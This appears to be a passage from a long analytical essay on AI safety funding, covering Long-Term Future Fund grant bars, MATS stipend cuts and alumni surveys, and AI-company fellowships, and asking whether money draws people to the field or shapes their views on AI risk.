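For years, AI safety grantmakers had complained of too few promising applicants. By July 2023 they had more good applicants than money, according to the post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. The shortage affected the Long-Term Future Fund more than most because it specialized in small grants to individuals. In the report *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote that the fund had paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants since the beginning of 2022. On July 3, 2023, it had $992,871 left, roughly what it had been spending each month.

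Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approved those whose average score exceeded its funding bar. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* gives the bar as 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 after that. Bergal and colleagues calculated that if the fund had used the 2.5 bar from the start of 2022, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it made that year before the increase. In summer 2023 the fund also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that cleared its bar.

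Of every 100 people whom the fund would have supported in early 2022, the higher bar would have excluded 28. If the hold then affected the other 72 in the usual proportion, only about 43 would have received their money without delay.

The people who lost most were those still exploring the subject. The fund described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to do independent research, take an AI safety course, or read enough to judge which global catastrophic risks were most pressing. Such applicants had usually shown some interest, for example by joining a reading group, and were above average but not exceptional. They went from just above the bar for funding to a little below it after November 2022. A highly recommended computer science PhD could expect support even if the fund had only $100,000 to spend in six months.

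So the fund was withdrawing the grants most likely to bring in someone new and keeping those for people who had already made substantial progress. After 2022, its grantees were probably more likely to be convinced before they applied. The higher bar also gave borderline applicants a stronger reason to seem committed, because the fund counted further signs of dedication in their favor.

Rejected applicants had few other funders to turn to. In Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10% of the fund's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. Open Philanthropy then had one person working full-time on grants for technical AI safety and took no open applications for that work. The Long-Term Future Fund took about two months on average to reply, partly because it was holding applications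 while it looked for money or another funder. Waiting that long is harder for people without savings, so the fund probably lost some of the applicants whom stipends are meant to enable.

### Industry pay minus 30%

Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had a rule of thumb that a stipend should be 30% less than the person could earn in industry. If stipends were much lower, many talented people would work in industry instead. If they were higher, the fund might attract grifters who expected little supervision and thought they could get away with little visible progress. Habryka also wanted a standard that applicants could work out for themselves without haggling.

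He thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and other costs that an employer usually pays. Someone who could earn $200,000 in industry would get $140,000 after a 30% discount, and $168,000–196,000 once the self-employment allowance was added. The discount is therefore easy to miss in the published amounts, but it is still a real pay cut because the grantee has to pay the extra costs.

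Willingness to take a pay cut is some evidence about motive. The students who took $500 at Penn may have had no better use for the time, but a programmer who gives up 30% of their income must want something besides money. That might be a chance to prevent a catastrophe, or just interesting work with no boss. The inference fails for someone who couldn't have got the industry job, since 70% of a programmer's salary might be a large raise for them.

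In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, a software engineer described applying to the fund. The engineer had almost no background in machine learning and wanted to spend six months learning enough to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The application let the fund choose whether to pay 50%, 75% or 100% of the engineer's contracting income. The fund chose 75%, which the engineer was glad to accept, but the engineer had been unsure about accepting half. Money mattered to this person, though it was not the main attraction. A fund that had cut its stipends by a third might have lost an applicant who already wanted to do the work.

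The engineer's account also shows how much the fund relied on trust. The engineer had planned to do about 25 hours of concentrated work a week but managed about 20 hours of work in all, and nobody seems to have been checking. Even so, the engineer won a place at MATS, a selective research program, within five months. Because MATS paid its own stipend, the engineer planned to study for several more weeks afterwards to avoid being paid twice for the same work. The engineer disclosed both the shortfall in hours and the overlapping income, which someone trying to exploit the fund would have kept quiet about.

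The collapse of FTX made Habryka reconsider the rule. Many good projects could no longer afford to pay people as they had before, and he thought the field might do better to lower stipends substantially, which would lose it some talent but make it less vulnerable to the next shock. He was undecided, though. The growing prominence of AI risk might bring in new donors, or it might bring in so many researchers that pay would fall, which he thought "would also be great". He evidently expected a good number of capable people to do the work for less. MATS later cut its stipend.

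Habryka's grant recommendations give some reason to doubt that the fund was buying agreement. He had recommended $220,000 for a year's research by Alexander Turner, although he disagreed quite strongly with the direction of Turner's work. Turner had produced more insight than he expected, and he thought it especially important to reward research that showed Habryka had been at least partly wrong. But Turner already worked on AI alignment, so their disagreement was within the field and is little evidence of how the fund would have treated someone who thought the danger imaginary.

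### More applicants for less money

The Long-Term Future Fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022, and 90 a month in early 2023. The prediction that interest would fall with the money therefore seems to have been wrong. The fund's managers also thought that the quality of applications had risen, whereas one would expect it to fall if the most capable people had come for easy money and left when it ran out.

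But people also apply to grantmakers more when they are short of money. Suppose two funders each receive 50 applications a month, all from different people. Then one funder closes, 20 of the 100 applicants lose interest in AI safety, and the other 80 apply to the remaining funder. Its applications rise by 60%, although interest in the field has fallen by 20%.

Some of the Future Fund's applicants probably turned to the Long-Term Future Fund instead. The increase from 69 to 90 applications a month meant 84 extra applications over four months. The Future Fund's open call had attracted 1,700 in three weeks, so only 5% of those applicants would account for the whole increase. Redirected applicants could also explain the rise in quality, since those who had won grants from FTX had already satisfied one funder. In its appeal for donations that August, EA Funds mentioned a large number of MATS participants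 who wanted to continue research they had begun with a mentor, and whose applications were better than usual.

The collapse is also hard to learn from because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and GPT-4 the following March. Millions of people who had thought little about AI could now see what it could do. The July 2023 post said that research on alignment had "gone mainstream", and suggested that researchers might be arriving faster than funders. A commenter who had attended an effective altruism conference in London was stunned by how many skilled people were moving from other fields into interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. This is only one person's impression, but unlike the application figures, it doesn't depend on people applying for grants.

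Another commenter suggested that FTX's grants, and the prospect of more, had encouraged many people to start projects or join the field in 2022. These people were still there when the money disappeared, the commenter said, so the next rounds of grants at several funders received far more applications than they could support. If this is right, the 90 applications a month in 2023 were partly a delayed effect of the attraction of FTX's money in 2022. The commenter also thought FTX had a low bar for funding, which is hard to reconcile with the 4% acceptance rate in its open call but may have been true of the grants that individuals made on its behalf.

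The figures are consistent with this view. Average monthly applications doubled between late 2021 and 2022, then rose by only 30% over a similar interval. Another doubling would have brought them to nearly 140 a month. Money may therefore have been attracting applicants, with ChatGPT offsetting some of the loss. Alternatively, the earlier growth may have been temporarily high because the fund switched in 2021 from three application rounds a year to accepting applications at any time.

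Sign-ups for AI safety courses that had never paid stipends would have been a better measure. If they had fallen in early 2023, the most likely explanation would have been the loss of career prospects, since participants had no stipend to lose. But ChatGPT would also have increased sign-ups, which might have hidden the effect of lost prospects.

### What people did when the money ran out

Grifters would presumably have dropped the subject at once. Someone like Daniel might have taken a year or two to drop it, finding the objections a little more persuasive each time he failed to get funding.

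Nobody seems to have asked the Future Fund's grantees whether they gave up the AI risk view when the income stopped. Public accounts by people who did are hard to find, but people who lose interest in a subject seldom post about it on its forums. Kettnaker told Reuters how he lost his place but did not discuss his opinions on AI.

In a later case unrelated to FTX, one professional stayed interested in the research after losing a salary. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, described losing a research job when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed its strategy and closed a team. After more than a month without work or a grant, Demski decided to worry less about funding and go back to thinking about the research, "for my own sanity & happiness". Demski was already an established researcher, though, and so might be expected to persist.

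Others could go to work for AI companies. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together employed between 25 and 95 people on safety, at typical salaries of $150,000 to $360,000. A researcher who moved from a grant to one of these jobs would have stayed in the field and earned more, so one could not tell from the move whether they would have stayed for less. These jobs also required skills that few of the students on small grants yet had.

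Comparing Future Fund grantees who were paid with those who weren't would have made a much better study than the collapse as a whole can provide. Some grantees received their money by early August 2022, outside the period in which FTX could most easily reclaim it. Others, like Kettnaker, had won grants that never arrived. The difference must often have depended on paperwork or the start of a university term. A survey a year or two later could have compared how many in each group still held the AI risk view and how many still worked on AI risk. If the unpaid group had dropped the work but kept the belief, this would have suggested that money does more to enable people to do the work than to persuade them of the view.

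### The size of the field

The number of people working on AI safety kept growing. One person estimated in 2022 that the field had about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in policy and other non-technical work. In September 2025, the same person estimated about 600 and 500, an increase from 400 to 1,100 people in three years. The 2025 list includes ten technical organizations founded in 2023, when grants were scarcest, and none that closed in 2022 or 2023.

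The estimates are good evidence that the shortage did not shrink the field for long, but weaker evidence of what happened to the people FTX had been paying. They count staff at organizations and leave out independent researchers and students living on grants, who were the most exposed to the collapse. They might also miss small organizations that ran out of money in early 2023 and could no longer be found in 2025.

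About 135 of those 1,100 people worked for the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office or the US government's equivalent, which all opened in 2023 or later and pay salaries from taxes. AI companies were hiring too, so not everyone carried on with less money. The growth shows that the field survived the loss of one donor, and is compatible with people going where the jobs are.

Both estimates are rough. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the 2025 list counted 10 people there, but the right number was about 18. Someone at a Cambridge institute thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff belonged on the list. The newest figure for the AI companies is even vaguer. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested in March 2026 that the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

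Programs that paid newcomers did worse than the field as a whole. By the end of 2023, ML Safety Scholars and the Atlas Fellowship had ended, and Introduction to ML Safety had halved its stipend. The field therefore gained staff while offering newcomers less, which is hard to explain if generous stipends were the main way it attracted recruits. But recruitment can take years, and some people hired in 2023 may have first become interested during the boom.

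### The money returns

The worst of the shortage at the Long-Term Future Fund was brief. By September 13, 2023, two weeks after EA Funds appealed for donations, the fund had raised about $1.1 million, which a matching offer from Open Philanthropy tripled to $3.3 million. Linchuan Zhang, one of its managers, no longer thought it would be very short of money over the next six months. Donors had used up the $3.5 million matching offer by December 21.

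Recovery elsewhere took longer. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, from late 2024, reported that good projects were still unfunded, although new donors were beginning to make larger grants. FAR.AI, a research organization, said in July 2023 that it could definitely use more funding. It secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

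By then the field had far more money than before the collapse. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to the field's donors from summer 2026, gives these figures for the largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
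| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Including smaller funders, the totals are over $500 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The totals also cover a wider range of work than the $80 million for 2023 did. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's program includes biosecurity and cybersecurity. Even so, AI safety funding has grown several times over since 2023, and AI companies have begun to pay for their own fellowships.

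In the July 2023 discussion, one researcher argued that a huge amount of new money could be worse than a shortage. If a government put $100 billion into alignment, the researcher expected that people whose projects had little to do with the problem would soon make up more than 90% of the field. Their standards would then determine whose work others admired and funded. A critic replied that even a very inefficient field achieves more than a few hundred dedicated amateurs, as the history of cancer research suggests. The researcher answered that clinical trials eventually show which cancer treatments work, but nobody yet has a comparable test for whether alignment research is succeeding.

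Small grants to individuals have recovered much less than the total. By summer 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund was in a transitional period and down to about $3 million. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, expected to give $6 million that year, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, about $4 million. Together that is about $13 million, enough for roughly 370 grants of $35,000. Fellowships were on course to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, so a newcomer who wants to be paid to study AI safety now has a better chance of getting into a program than of winning a grant to work alone.

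## MATS, a research program that cut its stipend

MATS pairs people who are new to AI safety research with experienced mentors for about ten weeks, mostly in Berkeley, California. It began in the winter of 2021–22 as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, and the letters now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Scholars, whom MATS now calls fellows, usually meet their mentors every week, write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. Many then continue their projects in an extension of several months. The program grew from 60 scholars and 15 mentors in summer 2023 to about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026.

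MATS cut its stipend by a quarter in the winter of 2023–24, after asking alumni the lowest stipend they would have accepted. It also rejects most applicants, so its records contain some information about everyone who wanted to attend, not only the participants.

### From $50 an hour to $30

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the early programs. In summer 2022, scholars received $6,000 for four weeks of part-time study and a two-week research sprint, then $16,000 for eight weeks in Berkeley, with housing and other expenses paid. If the sprint and the eight weeks were full-time, both payments come to $50 an hour.

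The sums were the same that winter, when the Long-Term Future Fund provided the money. SERI said in its announcement that it expected scholars to take a job at an alignment organization, continue in academia, or apply for a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund. Applications to the program closed on October 24, 2022, 18 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

In summer 2023, MATS paid a stipend of $40 an hour, or $6,400 for four full-time weeks. That winter it cut the rate to $30 an hour, or $4,800 for four full-time weeks. MATS later gave the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, but that figure matches the winter rate. For the ten-week program that began in September 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel.

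| Program | Stipend | Approximate hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | $6,000, then $16,000 for eight weeks | $50 |
| Summer 2023 | $6,400 for four weeks | $40 |
| Winter 2023–24 | $4,800 for four weeks | $30 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | $29–31 |

Fellows in autumn 2026 also had $8,000 a month for computing to run experiments on AI models. They can't spend this on living expenses, so counting it as income would make their pay look more than twice as large as it is. The stipend has hardly changed since the cut, and inflation has probably made it worth a little less.

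### What alumni would have accepted

Before the cut, MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would have taken part. The average was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, but 35% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Among the rest, the average was $3,486 a month, or about $22 an hour. A stipend of $4,800 would have been enough for 85% of all alumni.

MATS chose $4,800 partly because it was still more than comparable academic programs paid. MATS estimated that the saving let it take about 18 more scholars that winter, for a total of 63. It had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. If these figures are right, the cut let in many more people than it kept out, because the old rate had paid most scholars more than they needed.

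Alumni who gave a minimum of zero would not necessarily have come at their own expense. When MATS asked some alumni why their figures were low, they mentioned savings, other funding, jobs to return to and the free housing and food. Some had simply expected a move into AI safety to pay badly. A stipend can also attract people who don't need it, since one alum who would have come unpaid still valued it as a sign that MATS was serious and expected serious people.

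The second survey, in the first half of 2024, gave a similar result. MATS heard from 72 people, or 46% of all alumni of its first four programs, and 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. At the time of the survey, 78% were working on alignment (49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently).

Nearly a third of alumni would have come without a stipend, which suggests that it neither made their attendance possible nor attracted them. The other 70% or so would not have come unpaid, even though MATS housed and fed them. As with the undergraduates in ML Safety Scholars, the surveys don't separate those who couldn't afford to come unpaid from those who didn't want to.

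The 54% of alumni who didn't answer the survey could change its results a good deal. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom roughly 22 told MATS they would have come unpaid. The true share could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 85 who didn't answer would have come unpaid, to 68%, if all of them would have. The share working on alignment, 78% of respondents, could likewise be anywhere from 36% to 90% of all alumni. People who had lost interest in AI safety were probably less likely to fill in a form about it. Only one respondent was working on making AI more capable, against 56 working on alignment. In MATS's later career records, which don't depend on alumni answering a survey, the ratio is about one to eight.

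### How many were already convinced

In 2022 the ideal MATS applicant had done technical research, was strongly motivated to pursue a career in alignment, and knew as much about the subject as a graduate of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Few people who remain skeptics after such a course go on to plan a career in the field, so most of the selection on belief happened before MATS paid anyone. Tom, who signed up for a reading group because of a poster offering money, would have had little chance of getting in.

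Scholars' alternatives to the program support the same conclusion. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, more than a third said they would otherwise have been researching alignment, 24% alone and 13% with a mentor. Another 21% would have been working on something else at a technology company, and 13% would have been taking classes. The stipend may have mattered most to those who would have been at technology companies, because they were giving up wages.

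Mentors also thought the scholars were committed. In summer 2023 they rated scholars' motivation to achieve good outcomes from AI at 8.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.0 for technical skill. A 5 for motivation meant the scholar might switch fields if the work became too inconvenient. Scholars had reason to seem keen, because a mentor's endorsement helped them get into the extension, but mentors had weeks to watch them work.

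Evidence on more recent applicants comes mainly from *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), an analysis of five rounds of applications meant to help plan the next. It is dated May 10, 2026, has no named author, and appears to be an internal document compiled from MATS's own records with applicants' names removed. Some of its written conclusions contradict its tables, which are more reliable.

By 2026 MATS was seeking a wider range of applicants, including technical researchers with no machine learning experience and policy professionals from fields such as national security. Its call for applicants emphasized reasoning and research potential more than familiarity with the alignment literature. Applicants' formal education had changed less. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share at doctoral level rising from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26, while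 the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share then drops to 8% in summer 2026, but that round's figures total only 75%, so many answers are probably missing.

But MATS still selected for opinions about AI. Applicants for summer 2026 had to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, 15.1% of applicants in the highest-scoring fifth were shortlisted by at least one mentor, compared with 3.8% in the lowest-scoring fifth. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who wasn't shortlisted about 65% of the time. For a count of past involvement in AI safety, the figure was 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

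So an applicant who had never joined an AI safety group could do well in 2026, but one with unusual opinions about the risks had poor odds. The score doesn't show that MATS rejected people for their opinions, since stronger applicants may also know more about specialists' worries. A high score doesn't prove that an applicant shares those worries either, because the expected order can be learned. Someone like Daniel, who wants a place and is undecided about AI, would have a reason to find that order convincing.

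People close to the program disagree about how worried its recent scholars are. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, one critic wrote that half of those finishing the program "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all." Kidd thought this was wrong, but agreed that scholars now spent more time on experiments and less on strategy. An alum of the summer 2023 and 2025 programs thought the critic was partly right. Some of the 2025 scholars they met seemed never to have thought much about the danger, although most were very concerned.

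Another commenter suggested that the earliest programs drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years. Most of them had applied by the time the program grew, so later scholars were bound to be newer to the subject. If so, money and career prospects had more room to attract people in 2025 than in 2022. But scholars who finish unconcerned are also evidence against persuasion by money, since MATS had paid and housed them and improved their chances of a job in AI safety.

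### Applications after the cut

When MATS reduced its stipend, applications fell 7%, from 461 for summer 2023 to 429 for the following winter. Winter programs tend to attract fewer applicants, and the next two winters brought 26% and 11% fewer than the summers before them. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the stipend was a large part of the program's appeal.

| Program | Applicants | Share accepted |
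|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 (after the cut) | 429 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | about 7% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 5.7% |

MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 5.7% in summer 2026. The 2026 rate comes from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which counts 126 offers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that applications had grown about twentyfold in three years, but they grew a little under fivefold from summer 2023 to summer 2026. The twentyfold figure may start from 2022 or include unfinished applications.

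Scholars' ability doesn't seem to have suffered either. Mentors' average support for scholars continuing in research was 8.1 out of 10 both before and after the cut, and their average rating of technical skill rose from 7.0 to 7.4. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, mentors' overall ratings stay between 7.2 and 7.5 from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26. These comparisons are loose because most of the mentors in winter 2023–24 were new and may have rated scholars differently. MATS had also begun testing some applicants' programming that winter, which could have made up for a weaker pool.

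The cut may still have deterred some applicants. Suppose interest in the program grew by 10% between the two rounds, and the lower stipend then deterred 15% of potential applicants, matching the share of alumni who had wanted more than $4,800. MATS would have received about 431 applications, almost exactly the number it received. Growth of 10% in half a year is quite plausible for 2023, when ChatGPT was new and interest in AI was rising fast.

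By 2026 too much else had changed to infer anything about the effect of pay from the number of applicants. MATS had several times as many mentors, covering more subjects, and had begun to review applications centrally. The autumn 2026 application took one or two hours, whereas in 2023 one mentor had asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a research problem. Jobs in AI safety had multiplied, and AI companies had started their own paid fellowships. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people in the summer 2026 round, about 26%, had applied before.

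The cut was also too small to show what would happen without a stipend. Most alumni had told MATS they would accept the new rate. Constellation, a Berkeley research center that ran similar programs that winter, chose the same rate, so applicants who disliked the new stipend could not easily get more by going there.

The same winter, Neel Nanda, a mentor who studies how AI models work internally, put candidates through about a month of online training before choosing his scholars. MATS paid 24 of the trainees $4,800 each, but it ran short of money, so another 15 trained unpaid. Fourteen people, probably including most of the unpaid ones, were auditors who knew from the start that they could not go on to the main program. As far as MATS knows, none of the auditors finished the two-week research sprint at the end of the training. This could be because they had no stipend or because they had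 no chance of a place, but they may also have been busier or less able than the others.

Part-time programs can do without stipends more easily. SPAR, a remote program that people can do alongside a job or studies, pays no stipend. It accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS. A student like Ines could take part after work, but she would need to replace her wages to spend ten weeks in Berkeley.

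### A credential worth more than the stipend

Many of those who would have joined MATS without a stipend may have been motivated by the hope of a job rather than by concern about AI safety, since its mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People take unpaid internships in publishing for the same reason.

At $30 an hour, ten weeks at MATS pay $12,000. Suppose, using invented figures, that attending raises a scholar's chance of getting a certain job by 12 percentage points, and that the job pays $100,000 a year more than the alternative. Attending would then raise the scholar's expected income by $12,000 in the first year alone, as much as the stipend. In winter 2023–24, mentors thought that 23 of the 56 scholars they assessed could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year. For some scholars, better job prospects may have been a larger financial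 reason to attend than the stipend.

Alumni say the credential helps. When MATS asked in the 2024 survey how the program had helped in job applications, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% career capital that employers could recognize. In another survey, which drew 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, 32 alumni credited skills for the program's effect on them, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, but the analysis concludes that connections and credentials mattered most, which is true if the résumé, connections and reference answers are added together. Alumni who were doing well were probably more likely to reply.

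Willingness to work unpaid is therefore poor evidence of conviction. It would be better evidence if the work didn't improve scholars' career prospects, or if they turned down better-paid jobs afterwards. The 29% of respondents doing independent alignment research in 2024 provide somewhat better evidence, because grants usually pay less and are less secure than jobs at technology companies. But some may have been independent because nobody had hired them. One alum had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had found living on short-term grants too stressful.

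The prospect of another grant could also put pressure on scholars' beliefs during the program. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, every scholar had to submit a research plan that described a threat from AI and explained how the research would help prevent it. MATS alumni graded the plans out of 100, giving up to 20 points for the description of the threat and up to 40 for the explanation of how the research would help. MATS had designed the assignment around the Long-Term Future Fund's application form, and used the grades to help decide who could join the extension. Of the 42 scholars who then applied to the fund, 30 received grants.

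People seem most likely to be persuaded by money in a situation close to this one. A scholar with doubts had to argue that AI is dangerous just when their income for the next few months depended on arguing it well. But researchers should be able to explain what their work is for, so the assignment also has an innocent purpose, and scholars were free to choose a modest threat. MATS asked scholars before and after the program how well they understood the risks and how to reduce them, and their average rating rose by 1.25 points out of 10. It doesn't seem to have asked how likely they thought a catastrophe was, which would have shown whether they had become more worried or only better informed.

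Alumni who said they had become more committed tended to credit the people they met. One told MATS that they would probably be less committed to a career in AI safety without such a caring and competent community. Friends and colleagues can shift opinions for good or bad reasons, as the Columbia student who came home convinced from a retreat had found. The stipend and the free housing both helped bring these people together for ten weeks.

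Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programs, including MATS, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* None had published a comparison of its participants with similar non-participants. Thomas-Walters thought that possibly the most significant finding in MATS's report on its 2024 alumni survey was that 30% would have taken part unpaid. People that motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be crediting its program with outcomes that are due to whom it selects.

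Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, so it can be useful even to those who would have got there eventually. Kidd also pointed out that MATS "doesn't pay that much" and has less prestige than a full-time job at a leading safety organization, so the best applicants would presumably go elsewhere if they could. This counts against the stipend being the main attraction, but the credential could still be, since it is most valuable to people who don't yet have such an offer.

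Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, by looking up what both were doing 18 months later. This would not require choosing fellows by lottery, which Kidd had opposed because mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest people. In summer 2026 MATS put 63 people on a waiting list, half the number it made offers to. Following them would help to show how the whole program affects careers. To isolate the effect of the stipend, MATS could, for example, offer different sums to fellows who had already accepted a place, and ask them about AI risk at the start and end of the program.

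## Fellowships paid for by AI companies, 2024–2026

In December 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would fund a fellowship for people who wanted to move into AI safety research. OpenAI announced a similar fellowship in April 2026. Before these fellowships, most of the money for newcomers had come from donors worried about AI. Fellows who did well at Anthropic could also hope for a permanent job there.

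### Stipends close to a salary

Anthropic planned six months of full-time research for its first 10–15 fellows, with its staff as mentors. Each fellow would get $2,100 a week plus benefits, according to *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, and the group would share a research budget of about $10,000 per person per month. By January 2026, Anthropic had shortened the program to four months and raised the stipend to $3,850 for a 40-hour week. It also budgeted about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, which, as at MATS, isn't income. The new stipend works out to $96 an hour, a rate of about $200,000 a year. A fellow now gets about $67,000 for four months, up from about $55,000 for six.

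Nonprofit fellowships pay much less. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley at $8,400 a month and LASR Labs in London at £15,000 for 13 weeks. *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists £6,000–8,000 for the Pivotal fellowship. *Apply now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* lists $8,000 for ten weeks at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), near Harvard. Anthropic publishes separate American and British rates, so readers can compare each program with what Anthropic pays in the same country.

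| Fellowship | Stipend per week | Anthropic's stipend is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 or £2,310 | |
| Astra | about $1,940 | 2.0 |
| LASR Labs | about £1,150 | 2.0 |
| Pivotal | £670–890 | 2.6–3.5 |
| CBAI | $800 | 4.8 |

Free housing at CBAI and MATS narrows the gap, and CBAI also provides meals on weekdays. If CBAI's room and board are worth $500 a week, Anthropic still pays about three times as much.

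A high stipend can make it possible for people to join a program as well as attract them to it. Anthropic originally aimed the program at mid-career technical professionals. An engineer with a mortgage and two children may be unable to live on $800 a week, just as Ines, the student who had to earn rent money, was unable to take an unpaid course. But the same $3,850 a week would also appeal to a recent graduate who has never earned half as much.

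Oliver Habryka's rule of thumb for grants had put stipends 30% below industry pay. Anthropic's fellows give up much less compared with trainees in general AI work. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) reported that OpenAI's residency, a six-month route into the company for people new to AI, paid at a rate of $210,000 a year, and Anthropic's rate is about 5% lower. Someone who could get either place and chose the fellowship may prefer safety research, but that choice doesn't show that they would make a sacrifice for it.

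OpenAI (2026) scheduled its Safety Fellowship to run from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. It promised fellows a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from its staff, but did not announce the size of the stipend. Fellows get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). The first fellows don't finish until February 2027, so it is too early to know what jobs they will get.

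OpenAI had earlier paid newcomers on looser terms through its Superalignment Fellowship, which gave graduate students $75,000 to live on and $75,000 for computing and research. OpenAI asked them for a brief email every quarter and public results at the end. These students stayed at their universities, whereas the new fellows work closely with people who might later recommend them for a job.

### The chance of a job

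In January 2026, Anthropic told applicants that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer, though it guaranteed none. According to Gravityer's *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research*, a job board's copy of an earlier Anthropic advertisement, over 40% of the first cohort actually joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. If that cohort had the planned 10–15 members, at least five to seven people joined. By autumn 2026, more than 200 fellows had taken part, and Anthropic said it had hired over 35% of past fellows for safety work, or perhaps 70 people.

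Fellows at Anthropic can look up their odds of getting a job, whereas students in 2022 had to guess how likely a funded career was. The possible job may matter more to a fellow than the stipend. Suppose it pays $300,000 a year. A 40% chance of getting it is worth $120,000 in the first year, nearly twice what the fellowship pays. If a fellow thinks that voicing doubts about the company would halve that chance, keeping quiet is worth $60,000. Being persuaded that there was nothing to doubt is worth the same amount and is more comfortable than keeping quiet about doubts.

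These figures are invented. Anthropic may well like to hire people who argue with it, but fellows' beliefs depend on what they expect it to reward. Fellows also have less security than employees, since their income stops after four months unless Anthropic extends the fellowship or hires them.

### Which belief the job rewards

Anthropic's January 2026 call for applicants described a good candidate as someone motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI and interested in a full-time role at Anthropic. The first trait comes close to the AI risk view, while the second suggests a belief that it is acceptable to work at a company building advanced AI. The two can conflict. A person who holds a strong form of the AI risk view, such as Nate Soares's view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, might refuse to work at Anthropic for that reason. Someone who considers the danger a fantasy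 might find the research pointless. The job best suits a person who thinks AI is dangerous enough to need safety researchers but not so dangerous that the company should stop building it.

If money persuades people in this setting, it could therefore make them less alarmed. Suppose Daniel, the student who talked himself into worrying about AI because he wanted a grant, now wants a job at Anthropic. He will probably still say that AI could be catastrophic. But he may be too easily convinced that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders, and too quick to dismiss the objection that such a company speeds up the race. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and Daniel's answer to that would not change. To detect the change in his views, researchers would have to ask him whether companies should stop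 developing more powerful AI, and how much he trusts the one he hopes will hire him.

A job can also reward neither belief. OpenAI looked for research ability, technical judgment and execution, and its priority areas included privacy and robustness as well as the misuse of AI to cause severe harm. A privacy specialist could do excellent work on the fellowship without an opinion about extinction. In autumn 2026 Anthropic likewise told applicants that it cared much more about their ability to do research than their credentials.

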